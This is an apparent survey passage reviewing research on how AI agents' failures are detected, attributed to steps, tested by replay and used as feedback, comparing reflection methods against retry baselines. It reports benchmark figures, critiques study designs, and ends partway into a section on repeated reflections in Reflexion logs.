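The explanation scores are generous because the researchers gave the models the correct steps before asking for the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had helped write the answer key, graded the answers and gave half credit for partial matches. Both models succeeded on fewer than 30% of episodes when they had to detect the failure, locate it with an overlap of at least 0.6, and explain it correctly.

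The high detection scores are weak evidence that the models can recognize failure. The researchers gave the models the agent's score and the maximum score, and asked whether the agent's performance had room for improvement. Every episode in the dataset contains a failure, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Accuracy was much lower on group travel planning, at 60.4% for Qwen3-32B and 66.0% for GPT-4.1, because the mistakes there were subtler.

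A proper test of failure detection has to include successful attempts. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) had Mistral-24B judge 660 customer-service runs, 596 of which had failed. The model labeled 99% of all the runs as failures, so it was right about 90% of the time, but its confidence scores ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance.

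Newer models did better in an experiment reported in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026). Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, monitored agents and could replace one action per run. They intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 runs heading for failure, but in only 1 to 8 of the 25 heading for success. When every attempt has failed, the score of zero already shows the failure, so most of the difficulty is in finding where and why it happened.

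### Does a correct diagnosis help the next attempt?

In its second part, *BenchTrace* has an agent learn from an episode that contains a particular failure, and sometimes from unrelated episodes after it. *BenchTrace* then places the agent in a test episode, just before the original agent made the same kind of mistake, and lets it continue. The failure avoidance rate is the share of test cases in which the agent avoids that mistake.

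A program decides this by comparing what the agent observes with what the original agent observed during the failure. In a check of 180 cases, a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 132, and the program matched their verdict in 81.8% of those.

For operation failures, the avoidance rate was 0.485 in the 363 cases where the model had diagnosed the earlier episode fully correctly, and 0.373 in all other cases. But the rate was lower in the 745 cases where the model had found the right steps (0.346) than in the cases where it had not (0.396).

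The 745 cases include the 363 fully correct ones. Taking those out leaves 382 cases in which the model found the right steps but gave the wrong cause. Their avoidance rate was

(745 × 0.346 − 363 × 0.485) / 382 ≈ 0.21.

The researchers suggest that a correct location with a wrong explanation gives the agent nothing useful to do and may mislead it. That is plausible, but the result is a correlation, because nobody assigned correct and incorrect diagnoses at random. An obvious mistake may be easier both to explain and to avoid. Mistakes are also much harder to avoid in some tasks than in others. An agent with no memory of earlier episodes avoided the target mistake in 15.4% of ALFWorld cases and 57.8% of web-shopping cases. If many of the correct locations came from tasks like ALFWorld, agents given them would avoid the mistake less often even if the locations did no harm.

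The researchers also judged the diagnoses by the models' answers to the test questions, which may differ from the lessons the agents stored. A better experiment would randomly give the same agent either a correct or an incorrect diagnosis of the same episode.

Lessons also seemed to fade as unrelated episodes accumulated. In Jericho games with Qwen3-32B, a method called EvoTest avoided the mistake in 48.1% of cases when the test came right after the relevant episode, but in only 16.7% after nine unrelated episodes. The rate for ReMem, which is more selective about what it keeps in memory, stayed almost level, at 37.0% and 36.4%.

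The researchers conclude that agents forget early lessons, but the score also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, for the agent without memory, which had no lessons to forget. The percentages after nine episodes are consistent with only about a dozen test cases per method, so chance or harder cases may account for part of the decline.

A lesson from one game could also reduce progress in another. When the relevant episode came from a different Jericho game and the test came directly after it, all six methods with memory made less progress than the agent without memory. AutoSkill avoided the target mistake most often, in 46.2% of cases, but made the least progress, 17.6% against 23.9% for the agent without memory. One stored reflection from the game *Detective* consisted of rules such as always going north from the Chief's office, which are useless in another game.

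### Finding the responsible step

*BenchTrace* allows a failure to cover a range of steps, but most research on failure attribution tries to identify the one step that caused the failure. Who&When established this approach in 2025. The original methods found the labelled step in 25.5% of its 126 runs from automatically generated teams of agents and 8.8% of its 58 runs from hand-built teams.

A single label can be arbitrary when a record contains several errors. In *TRAIL*, also from 2025, Naagarajan and Streif count more than one annotated error in 81.1% of the 143 records, with an average of four per record.

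Some Who&When labels are doubtful. *DoVer* reviewed 29 of the runs and judged the label uncertain in 14. Nine of those runs contained several plans, each of which could have failed at a different point, and in seven cases the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so uncertain labels account for part of its low overall accuracy.

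By October 2026, the best published results that Naagarajan and Streif found were 52% on the automatically generated teams and 28% on the hand-built ones. One way to improve diagnosis has been to train a specialised model. *AgenTracer* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

In September 2026, Bi and colleagues introduced AgentScope, which diagnoses a run in stages instead of asking a model to judge it all at once. A model first turns each step of the run into a structured record of its purpose, reasoning, action and result. It then answers narrow questions about these records, such as whether a tool call fits the purpose given in the previous step. Finally, it chooses the decisive error from the problems it has found.

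The next table shows how often this method found the exact labelled step without a reference solution. It compares the method with the better of two simpler ones, in which a model reads the run either all at once or step by step. AgentErrata is Bi and colleagues' own set of runs with inserted failures.

| Dataset | Model | Better simple method | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.1% | 36.5% |
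| Who&When, generated teams | GPT-5.1 | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | GPT-5.1 | 24.1% | 22.4% |
| AgentErrata | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| AgentErrata | GPT-5.1 | 3.3% | 31.4% |

With GPT-5.1, AgentScope also named the right type of failure in 45.9% of the AgentErrata runs, compared with 18.2% for a model that received the list of types and read the run once. But AgentErrata favours AgentScope, because Bi and colleagues inserted the same ten types of failure that it looks for. On Who&When with GPT-5.1, AgentScope had no advantage. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, whereas AgentScope selects the most consequential one. AgentScope is also slow. With GPT-4o, it took about 25 seconds on a 4-step run and more than 12 minutes on a 120-step run.

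Step accuracy can be high without any diagnosis. Naagarajan and Streif labelled failed runs from the customer-service benchmark Tau-bench by looking for the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such an action. In the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, so the researchers labelled the point where it stopped. On three groups of these runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time.

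Models did worse than this rule partly because they understood the question differently. In one group, Mistral-Small-24B matched 41% of the labels. After the researchers explained that the label for an abandoned task marked the point where the agent gave up, the model matched 85%.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids ambiguous labels by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. But the method requires a successful run, and one inserted error is unlike a misunderstanding that shapes an attempt from its first step. A model that diagnoses these failures accurately may therefore be less accurate on tasks where every attempt has failed.

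### How people respond to their own failures

*TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 46 people searching the web for answers to 58 factual questions. After a wrong answer, participants learned only that it was wrong. They watched a replay of their own browsing, chose a diagnosis and a plan from lists, and tried again. The dataset contains 2,946 of these reflections.

The plans depended on the diagnosis. People who blamed the format of their answer planned to correct it in 57% of cases. Those who blamed an unreliable source most often planned to read more deeply (44%). Those who blamed an ineffective search were about equally likely to plan deeper reading (34%) or a better search (32%).

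Among people who got a question wrong at first, 74.5% found the answer within five attempts. The best AI agent tested, which ran GPT-4o mini, recovered in 50.0% of cases, though it was slightly more accurate than people on the first attempt (58.6% against 56.6%). People's later searches moved further from the wording of the question, while the models mostly rephrased it. One participant, asked who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", answered Gertrude Niesen, realised they had misread the question, and then found Tamara Drasin. An agent that controlled a web browser stayed with Niesen for three attempts and needed five to find the right answer.

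These results show that people recovered more often, but not that their diagnoses were more accurate, because the researchers did not check the diagnoses against a known cause. The study also had no group that retried without reflecting. The agent's 50.0% is only 12 of 24 questions, and GPT-4o mini is far behind the models of late 2026.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

An analyst can test a diagnosis by restoring the environment to its state before the blamed step, replacing that step, and letting the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds much more often than it would have without the change, that is good evidence that the correction works.

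Some systems, such as the one in *DeFA* (2026), use a model to judge whether a correct action would have led to success, without having the agent take that action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished run cannot show whether an error caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

*AgentDebug* (2025) was an early system that reran the agent from the critical step with added feedback. *DoVer* (December 2025) treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis. It divides a run wherever the agents made a new plan, blames one step in each part, and edits the plan or an instruction to an agent. Success on the rerun supports the hypothesis, while a failure refutes it only if the agents carried out the edit faithfully.

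In tests with the Magentic-One agent framework, these edits turned 18% of failed runs on AssistantBench and 28% on GAIA into successes. Both benchmarks require agents to find information, often on the web. The reruns supported or refuted 30% to 60% of the hypotheses and were inconclusive for the rest.

Agents can also succeed on a second try by luck. Canale and Soulis account for this by replaying the agent's original action from the same point:

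causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds and handled product recalls. The 62 selected failures came from three small models that had failed the same task repeatedly. Thirteen other configurations read every failed run, and each configuration had to choose one step and one replacement action for it. Each rate is an estimate from five reruns.

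Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 36.1, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers replayed the original action from a random step, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time, which shows how much a test without this control could overstate the value of a diagnosis.

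In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in four or five out of five reruns, compared with one out of five when the original email was kept. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which lowered the agent's successes from three to none.

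When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth for causal repair, so agreement between models was an imperfect guide to correct diagnosis.

Replay depends on restoring the original conditions accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model and tools that sometimes failed at random. Restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the position of the random number generator. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final score was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would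 have missed the error.

### Reading the result of a replay

A successful replay shows that a correction can repair the run from that point, but it does not identify a unique root cause. In the email example, changes at steps 34 and 43 both helped.

The first successful replay also gives the analyst a success to compare with the failures. But the replay tests a corrected action within an old run. Written feedback has to guide a new attempt from the beginning, and an agent may fail to follow it even if the recommended action would have worked.

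A replay that still fails is evidence that this particular correction is not enough, but it does not show that the blamed step was harmless. The replacement may have been wrong, the agent may have repeated its mistake later, or an earlier action may already have damaged the environment. A replay can also fail by chance. By the formula for repeated failures, five failed reruns are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a correction that works up to 45% of the time.

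An attempt may also contain a second fault. Suppose an agent uses the wrong exchange rate and later sends the payment to the wrong account. The attempt succeeds only if both mistakes are corrected, so two replays that each correct one mistake would fail and wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average what each correction adds over every possible order of corrections. Here, each correction adds nothing if made first and everything if made second, so each gets half the credit. The paper validates the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

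Canale and Soulis's 62 failures include 5 that none of the 13 models could repair with a single action, possibly because the faults interacted. When faults interact, the analyst can keep the first correction in place and test a second.

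## Does feedback on failures help more than trying again?

To show that written feedback helps, a study needs a retry baseline, in which the agent gets the same number of further attempts but no diagnosis. This baseline serves the same purpose as Canale and Soulis's reruns of the original action.

### What further attempts achieve on their own

If independent attempts at a task each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

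1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.2. Without feedback, at least one of six attempts succeeds 74% of the time (1 − 0.8^6). If an agent with feedback solves the task within six attempts 70% of the time, its success rate is 50 percentage points higher than that of a single attempt, but about 4 points lower than that of six attempts without feedback.

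Even with equal numbers of attempts, the comparison can unfairly favour feedback, because writing and reading it uses extra tokens. If a reflection uses a fifth as many tokens as an attempt, the five reflections between six attempts use as many as a seventh attempt, which would raise the baseline to 79%. Matching tokens instead of attempts may therefore give a different answer. Matching attempts makes sense when each one is slow or has side effects, and matching tokens makes sense when attempts are quick and harmless.

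The formula applies to one task at a time, so it misleads when *p* is an average over a benchmark. With GPT-5's average of 57.6% on OSWorld, the formula predicts that six attempts would solve more than 99% of the tasks, but ten attempts solved only about 78%. The average combines tasks that the agent nearly always solves with tasks that it almost never solves. Trying again achieves little on the second kind, which is where good feedback could help most.

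### Feedback from a user who knows the expected result

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave three agents up to five retries on OSWorld. In one condition, the agent was told only that its last attempt had failed and to try again. In the other, a language model playing the user added two to four sentences about what was wrong.

| Agent | One attempt | Retries with a bare failure notice | Retries with user feedback |
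|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 0.576 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.774 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 | 0.623 | 0.727 |

Every agent improved more with feedback than with the bare notice, by 8.5, 4.2 and 10.4 percentage points. But the bare notice alone produced 42% to 53% of the total improvement over one attempt, so a comparison without it would have made the feedback's effect look roughly twice as large as it was.

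The simulated user, however, had information about what the grader required, and in the screen-dimming task it even named the exact system setting and value. Few real users could do that, and an agent cannot get this information by reading its own failed attempts. The experiment shows that agents can use correct information about the expected result, but not that they can produce it themselves.

The retry baseline may also be weaker than it looks, because the published examples suggest that a retry starts from the desktop left by the failed attempt. In the slide task, Kimi K2.5 had already made the background purple, so on its retry it only had to type the speaker note. Starting from that desktop keeps the correct work from the failed attempt, along with any damage it did.

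For GPT-5, starting over may have worked better than continuing with feedback. In the team's 2025 experiments, four fresh attempts solved 74.7% of the tasks, compared with 73.0% for up to six attempts with user feedback and 64.5% for up to six with only a notice of failure. The comparison is rough because the two studies' settings may differ. Still, a study of feedback should ideally include a baseline that starts from a clean machine.

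### Feedback drawn from earlier runs

The same researchers tested feedback that a model wrote from the agent's own runs. The model was given the separate prompts for mixed outcomes, an earlier success, and failures only. The researchers started from instructions already rewritten to match the grader, so the first column below is higher than the single-attempt figures above.

| Agent | Before feedback | After one round | After two rounds |
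|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.731 | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.555 | 0.567 | 0.563 |

The average success rate is measured per run, so extra attempts cannot inflate it. GPT-5's average rose in both rounds, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average fell significantly after the first round and returned to about its starting level after the second. Kimi's average barely changed. The share of tasks Kimi solved in all three runs rose significantly, from 38.2% to 43.5%, then slipped to 42.4%, which was no longer significantly above the starting level.

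These results pool all the tasks, so GPT-5's first gain of 2.9 points could have come entirely from tasks with mixed outcomes rather than those where every attempt had failed. Claude's loss could have come from either group.

### Earlier doubts about self-correction

Jie Huang and colleagues questioned self-written feedback soon after Reflexion appeared, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). According to Mirzaei's summary in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), they found that a model often does worse when asked to correct an answer without being told whether it was right, and that many reported gains came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

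The stopping rule matters because it protects correct answers. If a model revises only wrong answers, its score can rise by luck but cannot fall. Shinn and colleagues used such a rule in their HotPotQA tests. The rule is less of a problem when every attempt has failed and the agent knows it, provided that the retry baseline also stops at its first success.

Mirzaei compared methods using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The baseline was to ask the model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Mirzaei counted every token that each of the other methods generated, including critiques and reflections, and let the baseline generate the same number.

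No method was reliably better than the baseline in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse before correction for multiple testing, and in two it was still reliably worse after correction. The baseline did better in all 18 comparisons in which a model inspected its own output. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, and a version of Reflexion that always reflected scored between 3.6 and 10.1 points below the baseline.

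With standard Reflexion, the smallest model marked all its answers correct, so the loop stopped after one attempt and no reflection took place. Mirzaei added the version without early stopping to test whether reflection would help if it did take place.

These results apply only partly to agents. The models were small and were never told whether an answer was wrong. Choosing the most common answer works for a sum but not for a half-edited spreadsheet, and it would be useless if every answer were wrong. Counting tokens is still relevant, because each reflection uses tokens that could have been spent on another attempt.

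A model can also improve overall while repeating its mistakes. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised the pass rates of all the models tested on an open-ended task, but in 85.36% of 567 attempts after reflection, the model repeated its earlier type of failure.

### A direct test with only failures to learn from

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the all-failed case. Its September experiments compare methods that learn from failure against a retry baseline that carries no text from one attempt to the next. For each task, all methods share a first attempt. If it fails, each method gets up to five more and stops at the first success. The methods therefore have only failures to learn from, so the researchers left out ExpeL, which needs successful trajectories.

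Besides Reflexion, the experiments included adaptations of two other existing methods: Dynamic Cheatsheet, which repeatedly rewrites a single sheet of advice, and ACE, which keeps adding entries to a playbook. The tasks were 640 cases from MiniWoB, a set of small computer-control exercises, and 100 shopping goals from WebShop. Each retry repeated the same goal on WebShop but used a new instance of the same kind of exercise on MiniWoB, so a lesson there had to apply beyond the case that had failed.

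The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts. The last column is VEX², the researchers' own method.

| Benchmark and model | Retry | Reflexion | Cheatsheet | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
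| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 58.0 |

Whether feedback helps more than retrying can depend on the model, even with the same prompts and budget. On both benchmarks, Reflexion beat the retry baseline with two of the models and fell below it with the third. Its 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop has a 95% interval of 8 to 25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2023, by contrast, Shinn and colleagues abandoned WebShop because reflections did not help. The cheatsheet method was clearly worse than retrying for GLM-4.7-FlashX on both benchmarks.

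Bai and colleagues also repeated two of the original Reflexion experiments with GPT-4o mini. On 100 HotPotQA questions, all conditions started from the same first attempt, which solved 36%. After five attempts, the agent had solved 49% with reflections and 50% without. In the original experiment, retrying without reflections had solved none of the questions missed the first time, so the apparent benefit of reflections disappeared when this baseline improved.

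On 134 ALFWorld tasks, success rates after six attempts were also close, at 76.1% with reflections and 74.6% without, but the two conditions solved somewhat different sets of tasks. The agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the retry baseline missed, and it missed 13 that the baseline solved. Feedback affected many tasks here, but its benefits and harms nearly cancelled out.

VEX² is designed to keep the benefits of both approaches. After each failure, a model lists several possible strategies, divides the remaining attempts among them and recommends which to try next. In one WebShop task, the agent bought a foundation in the requested shade, MN4, but the purchase was wrong. With five attempts left, the model assigned three to looking for a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the current product's options and none to repeating the purchase. On its next attempt, the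 agent chose MN4 on a different product and succeeded.

VEX² scored higher than the retry baseline in all six settings, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in four of them. The other two settings both used GLM-4.7-FlashX. On WebShop, that model with VEX² solved 15 goals that the baseline missed but missed 7 that the baseline solved. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MiniWoB, VEX² solved 118 of the 157 cases in which the first attempt had failed, compared with 76 for retrying.

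This is good evidence that feedback drawn only from failed attempts can help more than trying again. However, the comparison matched the number of attempts and the interaction limits but not the number of tokens, so some of the advantage may come from the extra text the model generated. The three models are also small or inexpensive, and stronger models might benefit more or less.

### Why new evidence can help where re-reading cannot

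A failed trajectory contains a fixed amount of evidence. Suppose two explanations, A and B, both predict exactly what the agent observed. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under A / chance of the evidence under B).

The last ratio is 1, so the evidence doesn't change the odds, however carefully the model re-reads it. Re-reading helps only if the model missed something or can recall relevant knowledge. To tell the two explanations apart, the agent has to take an action for which they predict different results.

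In the font task, the agent might suspect that its change had not been saved, or that it had applied only to the open document. It could test both explanations without the grader's help by closing and reopening the document, then creating a blank one. If the reopened document used Times New Roman and the blank one did not, the first explanation would be wrong and the second would fit.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) presents HExA, a system built around such experiments. Its main test is Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the agent places a red ball to set off a chain of events. In the Catapult puzzles, for example, the red ball has to land on one end of a lever so that the lever throws a green ball at a target. The agent can simulate a placement and trace the green ball's path.

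After every three practice puzzles, a second model reads the trajectories and updates a bank of strategies and common mistakes. The agent reads the best entries before its next puzzle. The researchers built each bank from 56 practice puzzles, froze it, and tested the agent on 50 new puzzles.

In one new Catapult puzzle, the agent combined stored advice with experiments to reach a target at position 3.50. It first tried the default drop height from its bank of stored advice, −0.5, and the green ball landed too far away, at 4.78. It raised the drop height to 0.0, and the ball fell behind the catapult, at −0.92, a result it could not have worked out from the first throw alone. According to the bank's advice, such a jump means the response is not smooth, and the midpoint should be tried next. At −0.25 the ball landed at 3.29, close enough for the agent to commit, and the placement succeeded.

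The researchers compared HExA with ReAct, a single attempt in which the agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, and with Reflexion limited to two attempts. They did not test two attempts without reflection, but an upper limit for that baseline can be calculated from ReAct's success rate. If ReAct solves a fraction *m* of the puzzles, two independent attempts solve at most 1 − (1 − m)^2, and fewer if some puzzles are harder than others.

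| Model and puzzle | ReAct | Limit for two ReAct attempts | Reflexion | HExA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Catapult | 11.0% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pass the Parcel | 20.0% | 36.0% | 32.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Down to Earth | 63.3% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Two Body Problem | 12.0% | 22.6% | 27.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Down to Earth | 8.3% | 15.9% | 2.0% | 23.3% |
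| Qwen2.5-3B, Two Body Problem | 7.3% | 14.1% | 8.0% | 12.0% |

Reflexion clearly exceeded the limit in only one row, so most of its gains over ReAct could have come from having a second attempt. But the comparison may be unfair to Reflexion, because its attempts had at most 12 turns each, according to one part of the paper, while ReAct had 25.

ReAct and Reflexion could also use the simulator, so experiments alone don't explain HExA's much larger gains. HExA also had a bank of lessons from dozens of other puzzles, some of which the agent had solved. It therefore provides evidence for collecting and reusing experimental results, but doesn't test learning from failures on a single task. HExA used 0.21 million tokens per solved Catapult puzzle, including those used to build the bank, compared with 0.32 million for Reflexion and 1.03 million for ReAct.

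With GPT-6 Astra, ReAct solved 92% of the Catapult puzzles and 56% of the Pass the Parcel puzzles, while HExA solved 100% and 76%. Without interaction, the same model solved 0% and 6%, so its success depended heavily on being able to test its ideas.

Chandra and colleagues also varied how much new information Claude Sonnet 4.6 received while it used the frozen bank. They ran each setting once on 50 puzzles of each type.

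| What the agent could do | Catapult | Pass the Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one placement immediately | 16% | 22% |
| Reason for 24 turns, then choose one placement | 42% | 48% |
| Try up to 25 placements, learning only whether each succeeded | 90% | 90% |
| Use the full simulator | 86% | 96% |

More reasoning helped, but the agent usually settled on an answer within the first half of its turns and then repeated it. Learning whether each placement worked raised success to 90%. The researchers conclude that the agent needs experiments even when it has good lessons. That may be right, but the third row combines new information with many more chances to succeed. If every Catapult placement had an independent 16% chance of working, 25 placements would solve about 99% of the puzzles without any learning. Separating the two effects would require a retry baseline.

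### Wrong diagnosis, ignored diagnosis or missing ability

Feedback may not help because the diagnosis is wrong, because the agent does not act on a correct diagnosis, or because the agent tries to act on it and fails. Better diagnosis solves only the first problem.

*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a wrong diagnosis. Its agents reflect after each action instead of after a whole attempt. In one task, the agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked in the right place, and a small text cursor appeared next to the number. The reflecting model missed the cursor and judged that the click had failed, so the agent kept clicking there until the task failed. With a method that first marks and describes the changes on the screen, the reflecting model detected the cursor and the agent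 finished the task.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied how models respond to feedback that is mostly correct. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The models had up to ten rounds to correct themselves.

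Detailed feedback helped much more than a bare notice that the answer was wrong. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 points, to 73.3%. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the valid feedback, and the best models were still 15 to 25 points short on AIME.

The researchers then had o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, had still not solved after ten rounds. In 62.8% of the remaining errors on MMLU Pro, a test covering many subjects, Claude had received clear and accurate feedback but had not used it properly. Poor feedback accounted for 30.8%. In a check, human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's classifications.

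Some of this looks like a failure to act on the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. With four options, trying each one in turn would guarantee success by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues partly remedied this by having the model generate 25 answers and using a program to discard any the model had already given. This improved the results of two Llama models, but both models still fell short of the target. Neither the models' confidence nor their familiarity with the subject explained the problem.

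In other cases the model may have lacked the ability to use the feedback. One task required multiplying five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules borrowed from hexadecimal arithmetic. No model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds, even though the model writing the feedback had step-by-step solutions. The researchers' category of "feedback resistance" includes both problems, so its size does not measure how often a model ignored advice it could have followed.

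More recent results suggest that models still benefit from outside feedback but do not use all of it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a user's comment. On realistic conversations, a large model fixed 70% of problems without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. The models got one revision in both conditions, so the difference is not due to an extra try. The small model gained more from the comment but still left almost half of the problems unfixed.

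In a desktop task described by Ma and colleagues, correct reflection did not change the outcome. The agent had to move a table to the bottom of a slide. It selected the table and dragged, but nothing moved. It dragged again, and the text moved instead. The reflecting model correctly judged both actions as failures, but the agent did not undo the second. It selected the table again, dragged it further down and saved the file with the layout still wrong.

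The agent did not act on the reflection by restoring the text, and it could not reliably grab and place the table. A more detailed reflection, such as "undo the last action and drag the table by its border", might have solved the first problem. The second would probably have needed more precise mouse control, or a tool that sets the table's position by number.

An analyst can often use the next trajectory to tell these problems apart. If the agent repeats the criticised action, it has not followed the feedback. If it tries the recommended action but doesn't carry it out correctly, it probably lacks the ability. If it carries out the recommendation correctly and still fails the task, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, or the task has a second fault.

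In Ma and colleagues' tests, better reflections alone reduced failures only modestly. With the conventional method, an agent running the model GUI-Owl-32B failed 223 OSWorld tasks, and the researchers traced 61 of these failures to a wrong reflection. Their improved method cut failures caused by wrong reflections to 27, but total failures fell only to 199. Failures with other causes rose from 162 to 172, probably because some attempts were no longer stopped by a wrong reflection but then failed for another reason.

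## How does feedback from failed runs entrench a wrong strategy?

An agent that ignores a diagnosis, or cannot carry it out, may do about as well as one that simply tries again. But stored feedback can also make later attempts worse by keeping the agent on a wrong strategy or belief, a process called entrenchment. The feedback may be stored reflections that the agent reads in later attempts (reflective memory) or a record of failed steps that stays in the agent's context (the text it receives as input).

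### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is a false diagnosis that the agent stores and then rereads. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a task that prohibits paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects it. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so its next attempt uses the prohibited payment method too. The paper calls this a "Self-Confirmation Trap" because the stored lesson reinforces the mistake instead of correcting it.

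An agent can also imitate failed steps that remain in its context, even if nobody has written a lesson about them. Language models learn in training to continue a text the way it has gone so far. Suppose an agent enters "next Friday" in a calendar tool that accepts only numerical dates. The failed call stays in its context along with the error message, and seeing the call there makes the agent more likely to write it again.

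A third danger is a ban so broad that the agent never tries the right approach again. In the font task, suppose the agent opens the Options dialogue, changes a setting on the wrong page and fails. If its reflection reads "Do not use the Options dialogue", it has ruled out the correct solution, which is on another page of that dialogue. *The Memory Trap* (2026) has a definition that fits this case, although it studies notes from benign interactions rather than failures. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the experience *H* justifies a lesson, and sc(m) the situations that the stored note *m* covers. The note is too broad if

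sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

which means that it covers at least one situation the experience does not justify.

A wrong ban can last longer than wrong advice to do something. If an agent follows bad advice and fails, the failure is evidence against the advice, but avoiding a banned action produces no such evidence. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly concludes that an interface always returns errors with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call, so it never finds out that the call works.

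Finally, an agent can fixate on its most promising failed attempt. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes this in code repair. Once a patch passes most of the tests, the model keeps making small edits to it because the feedback suggests that it is nearly right. But a lower-scoring patch may already contain the change needed to pass the remaining tests.

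*An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) finds that a search can keep producing varied candidates that all rest on the same principle, which can make fixation hard to notice. Adding randomness or more models increased the variety but did not change the dominant principle. Similarly, attempts at the font task can vary and still all change only the open document.

### Repeated reflections in Reflexion's logs

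The most detailed study of false diagnoses in reflective memory is by Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*. They analysed logs from the public Reflexion repository, in which GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. To detect a memory that had stopped changing, they defined the Reflection Repetition Rate:

RRR = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

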